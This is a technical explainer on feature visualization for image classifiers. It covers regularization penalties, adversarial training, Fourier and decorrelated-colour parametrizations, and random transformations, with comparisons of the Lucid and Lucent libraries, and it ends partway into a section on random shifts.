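An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. The attacker follows the same kind of gradient as in feature visualization, but usually starts from a photograph and limits the size of the change.

Such small changes work because an image has so many pixels. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the activation with respect to pixel value $i$. If every value moves by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction that helps, the activation rises by approximately

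$$\eta \sum_i |g_i|$$

A picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 color values. If the activation's derivatives with respect to these values have an average size of 0.01, moving each value by 1/255 of its range (the smallest step in an ordinary image file) in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 5.9. This change looks like noise if the signs of the derivatives vary irregularly from pixel to pixel. A smooth pattern of the same strength would raise the activation less because it would go against many of those signs.

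*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* hypothesizes that a classifier, which learns boundaries between classes, may assign to a class a region much larger than the part that real photographs occupy. An optimizer could then move deep into that region, where the classifier's confidence is very high, without passing near a natural image.

Ordinary training also leaves part of the gradient undetermined. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. For logits, this is easy to check. Add the same function $h(x)$ to every logit:

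$$\frac{e^{S_c + h}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + h}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} = p_c$$

Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, but it adds $\partial h/\partial x$ to the gradient of $S_c$. An optimizer that maximizes a logit follows this term too. This can't fully explain the noise, though, because Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune maximized the probability, where $h$ cancels, and still got unrecognizable images.

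### Penalties on the image

For several years, the main remedy was to subtract a penalty from the objective:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; L(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The regularizer $R$ should be large for unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $R$ relative to the activation. Nobody has a formula for how natural an image is, so researchers used simple substitutes.

**L2 norm.** Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the penalty $\lambda\lVert x \rVert_2^2$, whose gradient is $2\lambda x$. Each step of size $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies every pixel value by $1 - 2\varepsilon\lambda$ before adding $\varepsilon$ times the gradient of the activation. This stops values from growing without limit, but the penalty doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) raises each value to the sixth power instead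 of squaring it. Doubling a value then multiplies its penalty by 64 instead of 4, so the penalty stays small within the normal range and rises steeply outside it.

**Total variation.** To penalize noise more directly, Mahendran and Vedaldi compare each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

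This example uses three 4×4 grey images, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first is a checkerboard, the second is black on the left half and white on the right, and the third brightens evenly from left to right, with columns of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Any difference that would need a pixel beyond the border counts as zero.

| Image | Squared L2 norm | Total variation, $\beta = 1$ | Total variation, $\beta = 2$ |
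|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 8 | 18.7 | 24 |
| Sharp edge | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradual ramp | 6.2 | 4 | 1.3 |

For $\beta = 2$, the checkerboard's total variation is 24 because it has 24 neighbouring pairs, all of which differ by 1. In the edge image, only four pairs differ by 1, one per row. The L2 norm is the same for both images, while total variation penalizes the checkerboard six times as much. But total variation still penalizes edges, and photographs contain many of them.

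The exponent $\beta$ determines how the penalty treats edges. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty for the ramp is a third of that for the sharp edge, which pushes the optimizer to soften edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw this effect in a closely related task, reconstructing photographs from a network's activations, where the results looked washed out. With $\beta = 1$, edges stayed sharper, but isolated spikes appeared at the positions that the network's subsampling layers sample. A dot has a short outline, so a large change of brightness around it adds little to the penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore treated the choice of $\beta$ as a tradeoff between keeping edges sharp and suppressing spikes.

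Total variation with $\beta = 2$ also penalizes faint noise only lightly. In an image 224 pixels on a side, one full-contrast vertical edge adds 224 to the penalty, while a checkerboard of contrast $c$ adds $99{,}904\,c^2$. The two are equal at a contrast of about 5 per cent. A penalty weak enough to allow that edge may therefore also allow a faint checkerboard over the whole image, and a network can respond strongly to such a pattern. With $\beta = 1$, the two are equal at a contrast of about 0.3 per cent.

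*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) applied the norm and total variation penalties to activation maximization. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported that total variation alone gave fairly good images in preliminary experiments, which they did not publish. They ran 100 smoothing steps, which reduced total variation, for every step that raised the activation. In Lucid, a user can apply the total variation penalty by subtracting `0.25*objectives.total_variation()` from a channel objective.

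**Blurring.** Another way to suppress noise is to blur the image a little at every step. This has no visible $R$, but it amounts to an L2 penalty with a different weight for each frequency. Take a blur that replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. It multiplies a wave that repeats every $P$ pixels by

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi/P)$$

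A wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 99 per cent of its strength, one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps half, and one that alternates from pixel to pixel disappears.

Now let $z_f$ be the coefficient of the wave with frequency $f$, and $g_f$ the gradient of the activation with respect to it. If the software blurs the image and then takes a gradient step, the new coefficient is $b_f z_f + \varepsilon g_f$. Suppose instead that it leaves the image unblurred and subtracts the penalty $\frac{1}{2}\sum_f \lambda_f |z_f|^2$. The new coefficient is then

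$$z_f + \varepsilon\,(g_f - \lambda_f z_f) = (1 - \varepsilon\lambda_f)\, z_f + \varepsilon g_f$$

The two updates are identical when $\lambda_f = (1 - b_f)/\varepsilon$. For the blur above, the finest wave gets a weight about a hundred times that of the 32-pixel wave, whereas the ordinary L2 norm gives every wave the same weight. Sharp edges need fine waves as well as coarse ones, so blurring weakens edges along with the noise. (Blurring the gradient instead of the image is a form of preconditioning, and it still allows fine detail that the gradient pushes for consistently.)

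**Bilateral filtering.** Tyka replaced the blur with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels but gives less weight to those that differ in brightness or colour. A typical weight is $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the difference in value. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a neighbour that differs by 0.05 keeps 88 per cent of its weight, while one across a black and white edge keeps almost none. The filter therefore smooths faint noise and preserves strong edges. It would also preserve a full-contrast checkerboard, because it would average each pixel almost entirely with diagonal neighbours of the same colour, so it has to remove the noise at every step, before the contrast builds up. Olah and colleagues describe it as only a slight improvement over blurring.

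Random jitter and generative models restrict the image in other ways. Olah and colleagues arrange all these methods on a spectrum from no regularization to a search through real photographs. Stronger regularization gives more realistic images, but also makes it more likely that a feature in the image came from the regularizer rather than the unit.

### Networks that need no penalty

If the noise comes partly from what the network has learned, different training should reduce it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune retrained classifiers with an extra class for unrecognizable images that an evolutionary algorithm had produced. After fifteen rounds on handwritten digits, evolution still found images that the classifier labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence. For ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, but they suspected that the network had only learned to recognize the style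 of the evolved images.

Adversarial training works more systematically. For each training image, an attack looks for the small change $\delta$ that increases the loss $\ell$ most, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to classify the changed image correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \ell_\theta(x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained one ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) this way and another normally. They then optimized images to maximize the activation of single neurons in the layer before the class scores, starting from noise or photographs and using no penalty or random transformations. The standard network gave images that looked meaningless or hardly differed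 from the starting point. The robust network gave recognizable features, which stayed the same across starting points and appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most.

Both networks have the same strides and pooling, so uneven overlap alone can't explain the noise. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, attribute the difference to two effects of adversarial training. It orients the boundaries between classes, and it limits how much a small change in the image can change the scores, which makes it harder for thousands of tiny changes to add up to a large response. Their evidence that these two effects are sufficient to explain the difference is qualitative.

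Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same approach to generate realistic pictures of whole classes. Their ImageNet pictures beat those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on the Inception Score, an automatic measure of quality (259.0 to 233.1). They did much worse on another measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better (36.0 against 7.4). They suggest that their Inception Score is inflated because their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which can also produce high confidence in the network used to compute the score. Each starting image was drawn at random from a distribution with the average and pixel correlations of photographs of the class, rather than from pure noise, so some of the colour and layout was there before optimization began.

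Engstrom and colleagues argue that penalties make it hard to separate what the network contributes from what the researcher has assumed, and that robust networks avoid this problem. They do avoid it at the visualization stage, but adversarial training itself assumes that the network should ignore small changes that people ignore. It also produces a different network, so a clear picture from the robust ResNet-50 doesn't show what the standard one detects. Robustness can reduce accuracy too. The ImageNet model that Santurkar and colleagues used classified only 45 per cent of images correctly.

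Later work extends the result to networks trained on images and text. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) adds adversarial training to existing CLIP models, which map images and captions into the same space. Optimizing a noisy grey image to match a caption produced mostly noise with the original model, but clearly recognizable features with the robust versions. One of the training methods keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones, which makes the robust copy a better stand-in for the original than a network trained from scratch. It is still imperfect, because adversarial training suppresses the sensitivity that produced the noise. A robust vision transformer in the same study often produced images with visible square patches, so the architecture can still affect the images after robust training.

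*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* likewise uses adversarial training to get classifier gradients that can guide image generation. However, recognizable images are not necessarily natural. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), an automatic detector distinguished visualizations of a robust ResNet-50 from natural images with 99.19% accuracy.

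## Fourier and decorrelated-colour parametrizations

Lucid's default settings change only the variables that the optimizer adjusts, whereas penalties change the objective and adversarial training changes the network. The optimizer adjusts Fourier coefficients in a decorrelated colour space instead of the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The credits of *Feature Visualization* describe this as probably the article's biggest technical contribution. Mordvintsev had found earlier that evening out the frequencies in the gradient radically changed the images. Olah recast the technique as gradient ascent in a different basis, and together they tried several ways to represent an image.

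### How a change of variables changes the step

Suppose the image is a linear function of the optimizer's numbers, $x = Az$, and let $g = \partial L/\partial x$ be the gradient with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $A^\top g$. A step of size $\varepsilon$ along it changes the image by

$$\Delta x = A(\varepsilon A^\top g) = \varepsilon\, AA^\top g$$

An optimizer that works on the pixels would change the image by $\varepsilon g$, so the change of variables is equivalent to preconditioning the pixel gradient, which means multiplying it by the matrix $AA^\top$. The converse also holds, because every symmetric positive definite matrix factors as $AA^\top$. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* points out that transforming the gradient with such a matrix amounts to optimizing a different parametrization of the input.

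Take two neighbouring pixels with the gradient $(3, -1)$, so that the activation rises if the first gets brighter and the second a little darker. This gradient is the sum of a shared part, $(1, 1)$, and a contrast part, $(2, -2)$. Now choose an $A$ that doubles the shared part and halves the contrast. $AA^\top$ applies each factor twice, so the step becomes

$$4\,(1,1) + \tfrac14\,(2,-2) = (4.5,\ 3.5)$$

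A step that would have pulled the two pixels apart now brightens both.

A small enough step still raises the activation, because $g^\top AA^\top g = \lVert A^\top g\rVert^2$ is never negative. If $A$ is invertible, $A^\top g$ is zero only where $g$ is zero, so the local maxima do not move. But the optimizer takes a different path, which can change which maximum it reaches.

Gradient blurring, which Øygard introduced in 2015, is a simple case. A blur that mixes half of each pixel with a quarter of each neighbour multiplies a wave that repeats every $P$ pixels by $\frac12 + \frac12\cos(2\pi/P)$, which equals $\cos^2(\pi/P)$. Blurring the gradient this way is therefore the same as optimizing waves with a scale of $\cos(\pi/P)$. A wave that repeats every 4 pixels changes half as fast as it would without the blur. The finest wave, which repeats every 2 pixels, has a scale of zero and never changes,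 so this $A$ isn't invertible and the blur excludes some images.

*Feature Visualization* also describes preconditioning as steepest descent under a different measure of distance. The ordinary gradient is the steepest direction under the $L^2$ norm. Under the $L^\infty$ norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel value, the steepest step moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The article's illustration shows that this step increases high frequencies, while the steepest direction in a decorrelated space reduces them. Adam's first step is almost exactly a sign step, so Adam applied to raw pixels starts in a direction that favours noise.

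### Why waves, and why a scale of one over frequency

Olah and colleagues suggest, as a first guess at a good preconditioner, one that decorrelates and whitens the data. The parameters should then vary across natural images without correlation and with equal strength. Pixel values are strongly correlated, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have nearly the same value.

Waves are uncorrelated if the statistics of images are the same at every position. To see why, let $X_u$ and $X_v$ be the coefficients of two waves in a randomly chosen photograph. Each is a complex number that holds the wave's magnitude and phase. Now slide every photograph sideways by $t$ pixels, and let whatever leaves on one side re-enter on the other. Each wave keeps its magnitude, but its phase turns by an amount that depends on its frequency, so the average product of the two coefficients becomes

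$$e^{-2\pi i (u-v)t/N}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[X_u \overline{X_v}\right]$$

If the statistics are the same at every position, sliding the photographs can't change any average. But for two different waves and $t = 1$, the factor in front of their average product isn't 1, so that average must be zero. The same argument applies to vertical shifts.

Photographs meet the condition only roughly, because the sky tends to be at the top and the subject in the middle. The article also claims that the coefficients are independent, which is a stronger claim than this argument supports. In a real photograph, the phases of many waves line up at every sharp edge, and correlations between pairs of coefficients don't capture this dependence.

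Whitening also requires the waves to have equal strength, but in photographs their strengths differ widely. G'MIC's *Intermezzo*, a tutorial for an image-processing program, notes that large coefficients almost always cluster at low frequencies, though this isn't mathematically necessary. A rough argument shows how quickly strength falls with frequency. Scenes have no preferred viewing distance, so photographs should look statistically similar after zooming in or out. Each doubling of frequency should then contain the same total energy. The waves with frequencies between $f$ and $2f$ fill a ring whose area grows as $f^2$, so the energy per wave has to fall as $1/f^2$ and the magnitude as $1/f$. Real photographs follow this rule approximately, though they vary a good deal.

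A parametrization that starts from equally strong coefficients $z$ should therefore multiply each by about $1/f$ on the way to the image.

### From random numbers to an image

ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapts Lucid's code to TensorFlow 2 in one file, short enough to follow line by line. The program turns random numbers into an image as follows:

1. Draw a real and an imaginary part for each wave from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, separately for three colour axes.
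2. Multiply each wave by a scale that depends on its frequency $f$ in cycles per pixel, for an image of width $w$ and height $h$:

$$s(f) = \frac{1}{\max\!\left(f,\ 1/\max(w,h)\right)^{p}}$$

3. Multiply all the waves by $\sqrt{wh}$, apply the inverse Fourier transform, which gives three grids of numbers, and divide these by 4.
4. Mix the three grids into red, green and blue with a colour matrix.
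5. Squeeze every value into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function.

The exponent $p$, called `decay_power` in the code, is 1 by default here and in Lucent. The maximum in the denominator prevents division by zero for the constant wave, which sets the average brightness. That wave gets the same scale as one that repeats once across the longer side. The factor $\sqrt{wh}$ is the same for every wave and partly offsets the inverse transform, which divides by $wh$. This keeps the contrast of the starting image nearly the same at any size.

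For an image 224 pixels on a side, the program stores 224 × 113 waves instead of 224 × 224, because the image consists of real numbers and the coefficient for $(-u,-v)$ is then the complex conjugate of the one for $(u,v)$. Two numbers per wave and three colour axes make

$$224 \times 113 \times 2 \times 3 = 151{,}872$$

stored numbers, against 150,528 pixel values. The surplus of 1,344 comes from the first and last columns of waves, which contain both members of each conjugate pair. The inverse transform ignores the redundant part. So the parametrization doesn't compress the image, and apart from the limits that the sigmoid sets on pure black and white, it can produce any image that pixels can.

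The starting image is almost plain grey. At this size, the standard deviation of its values is about 0.3 per cent of the full range. This can be too little variation. In the introduction to Lucent, a run without random transformations returns a grey square, and increasing the initial variation fixes the problem. Lucent's developers suspect that the optimizer can't find a better image nearby.

Switching from waves to pixels also changes the starting image. Lucent fills a pixel image with independent random values, which look like static. The scaled waves start as soft clouds because $s(f)$ also scales their random coefficients. A comparison that changes only the `fft` setting therefore changes both the starting image and how the optimizer moves from it.

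### What the scale does to a step

The lowest nonzero frequency in a 224-pixel image is 1/224, which has a scale of 224. The highest is $f = \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.707$, for a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel in both directions, and its scale is about 1.41. The first scale is about 158 times the second.

How this ratio affects the image depends on the optimizer. Let $g_f$ be the part of the pixel gradient that belongs to one wave. The gradient with respect to the wave's coefficient in $z$ is $s_f g_f$. Plain gradient ascent moves the coefficient by $\varepsilon s_f g_f$, and the program multiplies this change by $s_f$ again when it produces the image, so the wave changes by $\varepsilon s_f^2 g_f$. Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, which also contains $s_f$, so the factor cancels. Each coefficient moves by about the learning rate $\eta$, and the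 wave changes by about $\eta s_f$.

The table gives step sizes relative to the step size for the finest wave. The values for plain gradient ascent hold if the pixel gradient is equally strong at all frequencies.

| Wave in a 224-pixel image | Scale | Step with Adam | Step with plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once across the image | 224 | 158 | 25,088 |
| Every 32 pixels | 32 | 23 | 512 |
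| Every 4 pixels | 4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Finest, alternating in both directions | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

With plain gradient ascent, a step size small enough for the coarse waves barely moves the fine ones. Adam keeps the ratio at 158. It also largely discards the size of each wave's gradient, including any excess that strided convolutions add to the fine waves. Before colour mixing and the sigmoid, the first step changes the image by magnitudes that fall off as $1/f$, as in a typical photograph, regardless of the network's gradient. The gradient determines only the signs of the real and imaginary parts, and so a rough phase for each wave.

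Suppose all the scales are 1, so the optimizer works on plain Fourier coefficients. The Fourier transform is a rotation apart from a constant factor, so $AA^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Plain gradient ascent then follows the same path as it would on pixels, if the step size is adjusted for the constant. Adam follows a different path because it adjusts each coordinate separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. The benefit of the Fourier parametrization therefore comes from the scale, from Adam, or from both.

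Ports don't always use the same scale. A PyTorch port of Lucid, named *Feature Visualization*, also has a `decay_power` setting, with a default of 0.75. The port applies this exponent to the squared frequency, so the scale falls as $1/f^{1.5}$. It also applies the lower limit after raising the frequency to that power, so in a 224-pixel image, all waves longer than about 41 pixels share the maximum scale. The ratio of highest to lowest scale is still 158, but the port favours broad patterns over medium ones much less than the original does, and medium ones over fine ones more. Copying 0.75 into Lucent would give a fall-off only half as steep as the port's.

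### Colour axes

The Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between colours. A bright spot in a photograph is usually bright in red, green and blue at once. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training photographs and built a matrix that undoes them. Lucid's matrix $M$, in the copy that ryanholbrook uses, has one column for each new colour axis. The table sets each column on a line of its own and shows what one unit of that axis adds to red, green and blue:

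| Column of $M$ | Red | Green | Blue | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | The first column adds nearly equal amounts of all three, so it controls brightness. The second raises red and lowers blue. The third lowers green and raises the other two, which shifts the colour from green towards magenta. Judging by the lengths, photographs vary mostly in brightness, less between red and blue, and least between green and magenta.

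The setting's name, `decorrelate`, can mislead, because the optimizer's three numbers are uncorrelated and the matrix introduces the correlations when it converts them to the image's colours. *Data Learning*, in the documentation of Torchelie, another PyTorch library, more accurately describes the same operation as one that "correlates the color like ImageNet to ease optimization". The covariance of the colours, $MM^\top$, gives correlations of 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue.

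The matrix has a visible effect from the first step. When Adam optimizes a pixel in ordinary RGB, its first step moves each of the three values up or down by the same amount. Two of the eight combinations change only the brightness, and the other six push the pixel towards a strong colour such as magenta or green. With Lucid's axes, each of the eight combinations moves red, green and blue in the same direction but by different amounts. One, for example, raises them in the proportions 0.33, 0.32 and 0.15, which brightens the pixel and tints it yellow. Strong colours can still develop, but only if the gradient keeps pointing towards them. As with the waves, the step sizes under Adam follow the column lengths, so brightness moves 3.6 times as fast as the red–blue axis and 7.5 times as fast as the green–magenta axis. Plain gradient ascent squares these ratios to about 13 and 56.

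The article and the code disagree about how the developers obtained the matrix. *Feature Visualization* speaks of a Cholesky decomposition, which splits the covariance into a triangular matrix and its transpose. Lucid's matrix isn't triangular, and its variable name, `color_correlation_svd_sqrt`, refers to a square root computed by singular value decomposition (SVD). The columns of such a square root are perpendicular, and those of $M$ are close to it, within about 7 degrees. For the same covariance, a Cholesky decomposition would give approximately

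$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0 & 0\\ 0.25 & 0.11 & 0\\ 0.23 & 0.13 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose last axis changes blue alone.

The discrepancy does not affect plain gradient ascent, because the step depends only on the product $MM^\top$, which is the same for both matrices. With Adam, however, the two matrices give different axes and therefore different step sizes for particular colours. Reimplementing the method from the article's text will therefore produce somewhat different colours from copying the code.

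Lucid uses one colour matrix for all frequencies, as if colours were equally correlated in broad areas and in fine texture. It also divides the matrix by the length of its longest column, which doesn't change the ratios between its entries.

### The sigmoid

After the colour matrix, a value $y$ can be any real number, whereas the network expects values in a fixed range. Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, explain why an optimizer should not simply work on limited values. Gradient descent and Adam don't handle such limits by themselves, and the gradient need not be zero at the best image if that image lies on the boundary. The usual solution is the sigmoid function,

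$$\sigma(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

which maps every real number to a value between 0 and 1. The PyTorch library visual lets the user choose between a sigmoid and clamping, which cuts off anything outside the range. Clamping has a gradient of zero beyond the limits, so a pixel that overshoots stops contributing to the gradient.

With the sigmoid, a pixel's contribution to the gradient never reaches zero but can become very small. The sigmoid's slope at an output value $x$ is $x(1-x)$, which is 0.25 for mid-grey, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. If Adam optimizes pixels directly, a value of 0.99 changes about a twenty-fifth as fast as mid-grey. In the Fourier parametrization, a nearly white pixel adds little to the gradient of any wave, but it can still change a lot over many steps because every wave covers the whole image and the gradients from other pixels keep changing the waves. The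 slope also enters the preconditioner, which becomes $D\,AA^\top D$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the slope at each pixel value. The preconditioner therefore changes during optimization as parts of the image saturate.

The sigmoid also creates frequencies that the coefficients don't contain. A wave that swings between −1 and 1 before the sigmoid stays close to a pure wave, with an added component at three times the frequency that is about 2 per cent as strong as the main one. As the swing grows, the wave turns into stripes with hard edges, and the added component approaches a third of the strength of the main one. Broad waves with large coefficients can therefore produce sharp edges on their own. A blur or a total variation penalty would counteract those edges.

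Starting from a photograph means running all the steps in reverse. The exact inverse of the sigmoid is $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is infinite for pure black and white. The PyTorch port avoids this by subtracting the average ImageNet colour and dividing by the standard deviation, which only approximates the inverse. It then undoes the colour matrix and the scale correctly. Because of the approximation, the photograph loses contrast before optimization begins. In the red channel, a value of 1 comes back as 0.90 and a value of 0 as 0.11.

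### A faster search or a different result?

An invertible change of variables leaves the local maxima in place, so the preconditioner might only save time, and ordinary gradient ascent might reach the same image given enough steps. Olah and colleagues raise this possibility and find it hard to rule out. Gradient ascent keeps improving over very long runs, which suggests that it hasn't converged and is only moving slowly. On the other hand, the preconditioner seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even when all other regularizers are off.

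A small example shows how the second effect can arise without any penalty. Let $c$ be the strength of a coarse pattern and $d$ the strength of a fine one, with the objective

$$L(c,d) = \frac{c^2+d^2}{2} - \frac{c^4+d^4}{4} - c^2d^2$$

The objective reaches its maximum of 1/4 with the coarse pattern alone ($c = \pm 1$, $d = 0$) or the fine pattern alone ($c = 0$, $d = \pm 1$). From the starting point $c = 0.1$, $d = 0.2$, plain gradient ascent with small steps ends at the fine pattern, which started larger. If the optimizer instead adjusts $z_c$ with $c = 3z_c$, the coarse pattern grows nine times as fast, overtakes the fine one and suppresses it. The search then ends at the coarse pattern, and more steps won't change that. The change of variables leaves the objective, the starting point and the maxima unchanged, but it enlarges one maximum's basin of attraction, the set of starting points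 from which the search reaches it.

Whether this happens in real networks is an empirical question. Some arithmetic with ryanholbrook's settings makes simple slowness a less convincing explanation. Leaving colour aside, suppose Adam moves every coefficient of a 224-pixel image in a constant direction at a learning rate of 0.05. After about 10 steps, the values before the sigmoid have a standard deviation of 1, which is strong contrast. The finest waves need about 40 steps to become as strong as they would be in white noise of that contrast. The article's images had 2,560 steps. Gradients change direction, so these are minimum times, but a scale of this kind can hardly hold fine waves back for thousands of steps if the gradient pushes steadily for them. If the noise stays weak, the likelier reason is that the search has reached a region where the gradient no longer pushes for it so consistently.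 (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* compares MACO, the phase-only method, with the 2017 method and calls the latter standard Fourier preconditioning.)

Lucid's tutorial gives one numerical comparison. After 512 steps on channel 2 of mixed4a, the objective was 808.8 with pixels and 1191.0 with a Fourier parametrization and decorrelated colour. A penalty on fine detail would normally reduce activation, but here activation rose by 47 per cent. This is consistent with a faster search, but it comes from one run of each kind and doesn't show what value the pixel version would eventually have reached. The comparison also changes the spatial and colour parametrizations together, as does the notebook that reproduces the article's figures with Lucid, where a single constant controls both. Lucent's introduction separates them, with one run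 on pixels, one with the Fourier parametrization and one with both Fourier and decorrelated colour. It describes the pixel version as tending towards grainy, high-frequency patterns, but reports no measurements.

Reinbold and Westermann's experiments come closer to a test, although their purpose was to work out which combination of channels a finished visualization had been optimized for. Their method relies on the gradient being zero at a local maximum. For a given image, the gradient is, up to a factor, a linear function of the channel weights, so one can look for the weights that make it smallest. This works only if the image is close to a maximum, so they optimized for a long time, using 3,000 steps of Adam for GoogLeNet and then 500 steps of L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the objective from past gradients. In a GoogLeNet layer with 512 channels, the recovered weights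 were about 10 degrees from the true ones, compared with about 45 degrees for the layer's activations.

They obtained that result with pixels, then repeated the experiment with unscaled Fourier coefficients and with coefficients scaled to favour low frequencies. All three versions used a sigmoid, and none used random transformations. The images looked notably different, but the recovery worked equally well. If images from all three parametrizations are close enough to a maximum for the method to work and still look different, the parametrizations probably led to different maxima, not just to different points on the way to the same one.

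This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The method requires the gradient to be smaller for the true weights than for any others, but not to be zero. Saturated pixels also have small gradients wherever the search stops. The maxima may not be very stable either. When Reinbold and Westermann restarted Adam from a finished image with the same objective, the image changed somewhat. They explain that Adam's running averages have to build up again after a restart, and until they do, Adam can leave an unstable maximum and settle in a completely different one.

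Further evidence comes from style transfer, which almost always uses variants of one network, VGG, because attempts with other architectures consistently gave poor results. One proposed explanation is that VGG is large and keeps information that other networks discard. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* suggests another factor, the checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks. In its experiments, replacing pixels with a scaled Fourier transform gave attractive results with a network that had failed before, which is hard to explain if the network had discarded the necessary information. However, the implementation also applied random transformations, which not all style transfer programs do, so the parametrization may not be the only cause of the improvement.

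The preconditioner probably speeds up the search and also affects where it ends, because the objective has many maxima and coarse patterns get a faster start.

Frequency scaling is easy to overlook. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) optimize a random grid of complex coefficients for 1,000 steps, with random transformations at each step, and turn it into an image with $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$, which includes no such scaling. They report recognizable ladybirds, butterflies and pineapples from the class outputs of three convolutional networks, and more diffuse images from a vision transformer. They attribute the reduction in noise to the frequency representation, which they think inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts and may also change the basins of attraction.

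Their published algorithm doesn't support that explanation. It has no frequency scale and updates $z$ by plain gradient ascent, so by the rotation argument it produces the same images as gradient ascent on pixels with the same transformations and a suitably adjusted step size. If their images are less noisy than pixel-based ones, the cause could be the random transformations, or something in their code that the published algorithm omits, such as a scale or Adam. Zhu and Cangelosi show no images made from pixels under the same conditions, so their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

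## Transformation robustness

The software randomly shifts, scales or rotates the image slightly just before it enters the network, then measures the activation on the transformed copy. These transformations may account for Zhu and Cangelosi's cleaner images. Noise that excites a unit often has to sit on exactly the right pixels, so it loses much of its effect when the image moves, while a dog's snout remains recognizable after a two-pixel shift. *Feature Visualization* credits Mordvintsev and colleagues with introducing the random shift, or jitter, in 2015. Øygard's gradient blurring and Tyka's bilateral filter were both used with jitter, so their cleaner images don't show what the blur or the filter achieves alone.

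*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* writes the new objective as an average over transformations:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[L(\tau(x))\big]$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of allowed transformations, and $\tau$ is one random draw from it. Computing the full average at every step would take far too long, so the software draws one $\tau$ per step and follows the gradient of $L(\tau(x))$. These gradients average to the gradient of the expectation, so over many steps the optimizer increases the expected activation, though with some random noise.

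### The 2017 recipe and the library defaults

For the published images, Olah and colleagues applied six operations at each step, in this order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The list allows about 17 million combinations of transformations, counting only whole-pixel shifts in both directions, so the same combination rarely recurs over the article's 2,560 steps of Adam.

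The libraries use other values:

| List | Padding | First shift | Scale | Rotation | Second shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | 16 | up to 16 | 0.95 to 1.05 | −5° to 5° | up to 8 |
| Lucent, default | 12, grey | up to 8 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −10° to 10° | up to 4 |
| Lucid, strong list in the tutorial | 16 | up to 8 | 0.80 to 1.19 | −10° to 9° | up to 2 |
| ryanholbrook | none, mirrored edges | up to 8 | 1 to 1.1 | −1° to 1° | none |

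Lucent's default list has the same name as Lucid's, `standard_transforms`, and since Lucent is a port, the values are probably the same too. Lucent's default shifts the image half as far as the article's recipe but scales and rotates it twice as much, so keeping the default does not reproduce the published settings.

The ranges can also misrepresent the typical transformation. Lucent adds five extra zeros to its list of angles, so 23 per cent of steps have no rotation. More than two thirds of the angles in Lucid's strong list lie between −2 and 1 degrees.

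### What a random shift does to the gradient

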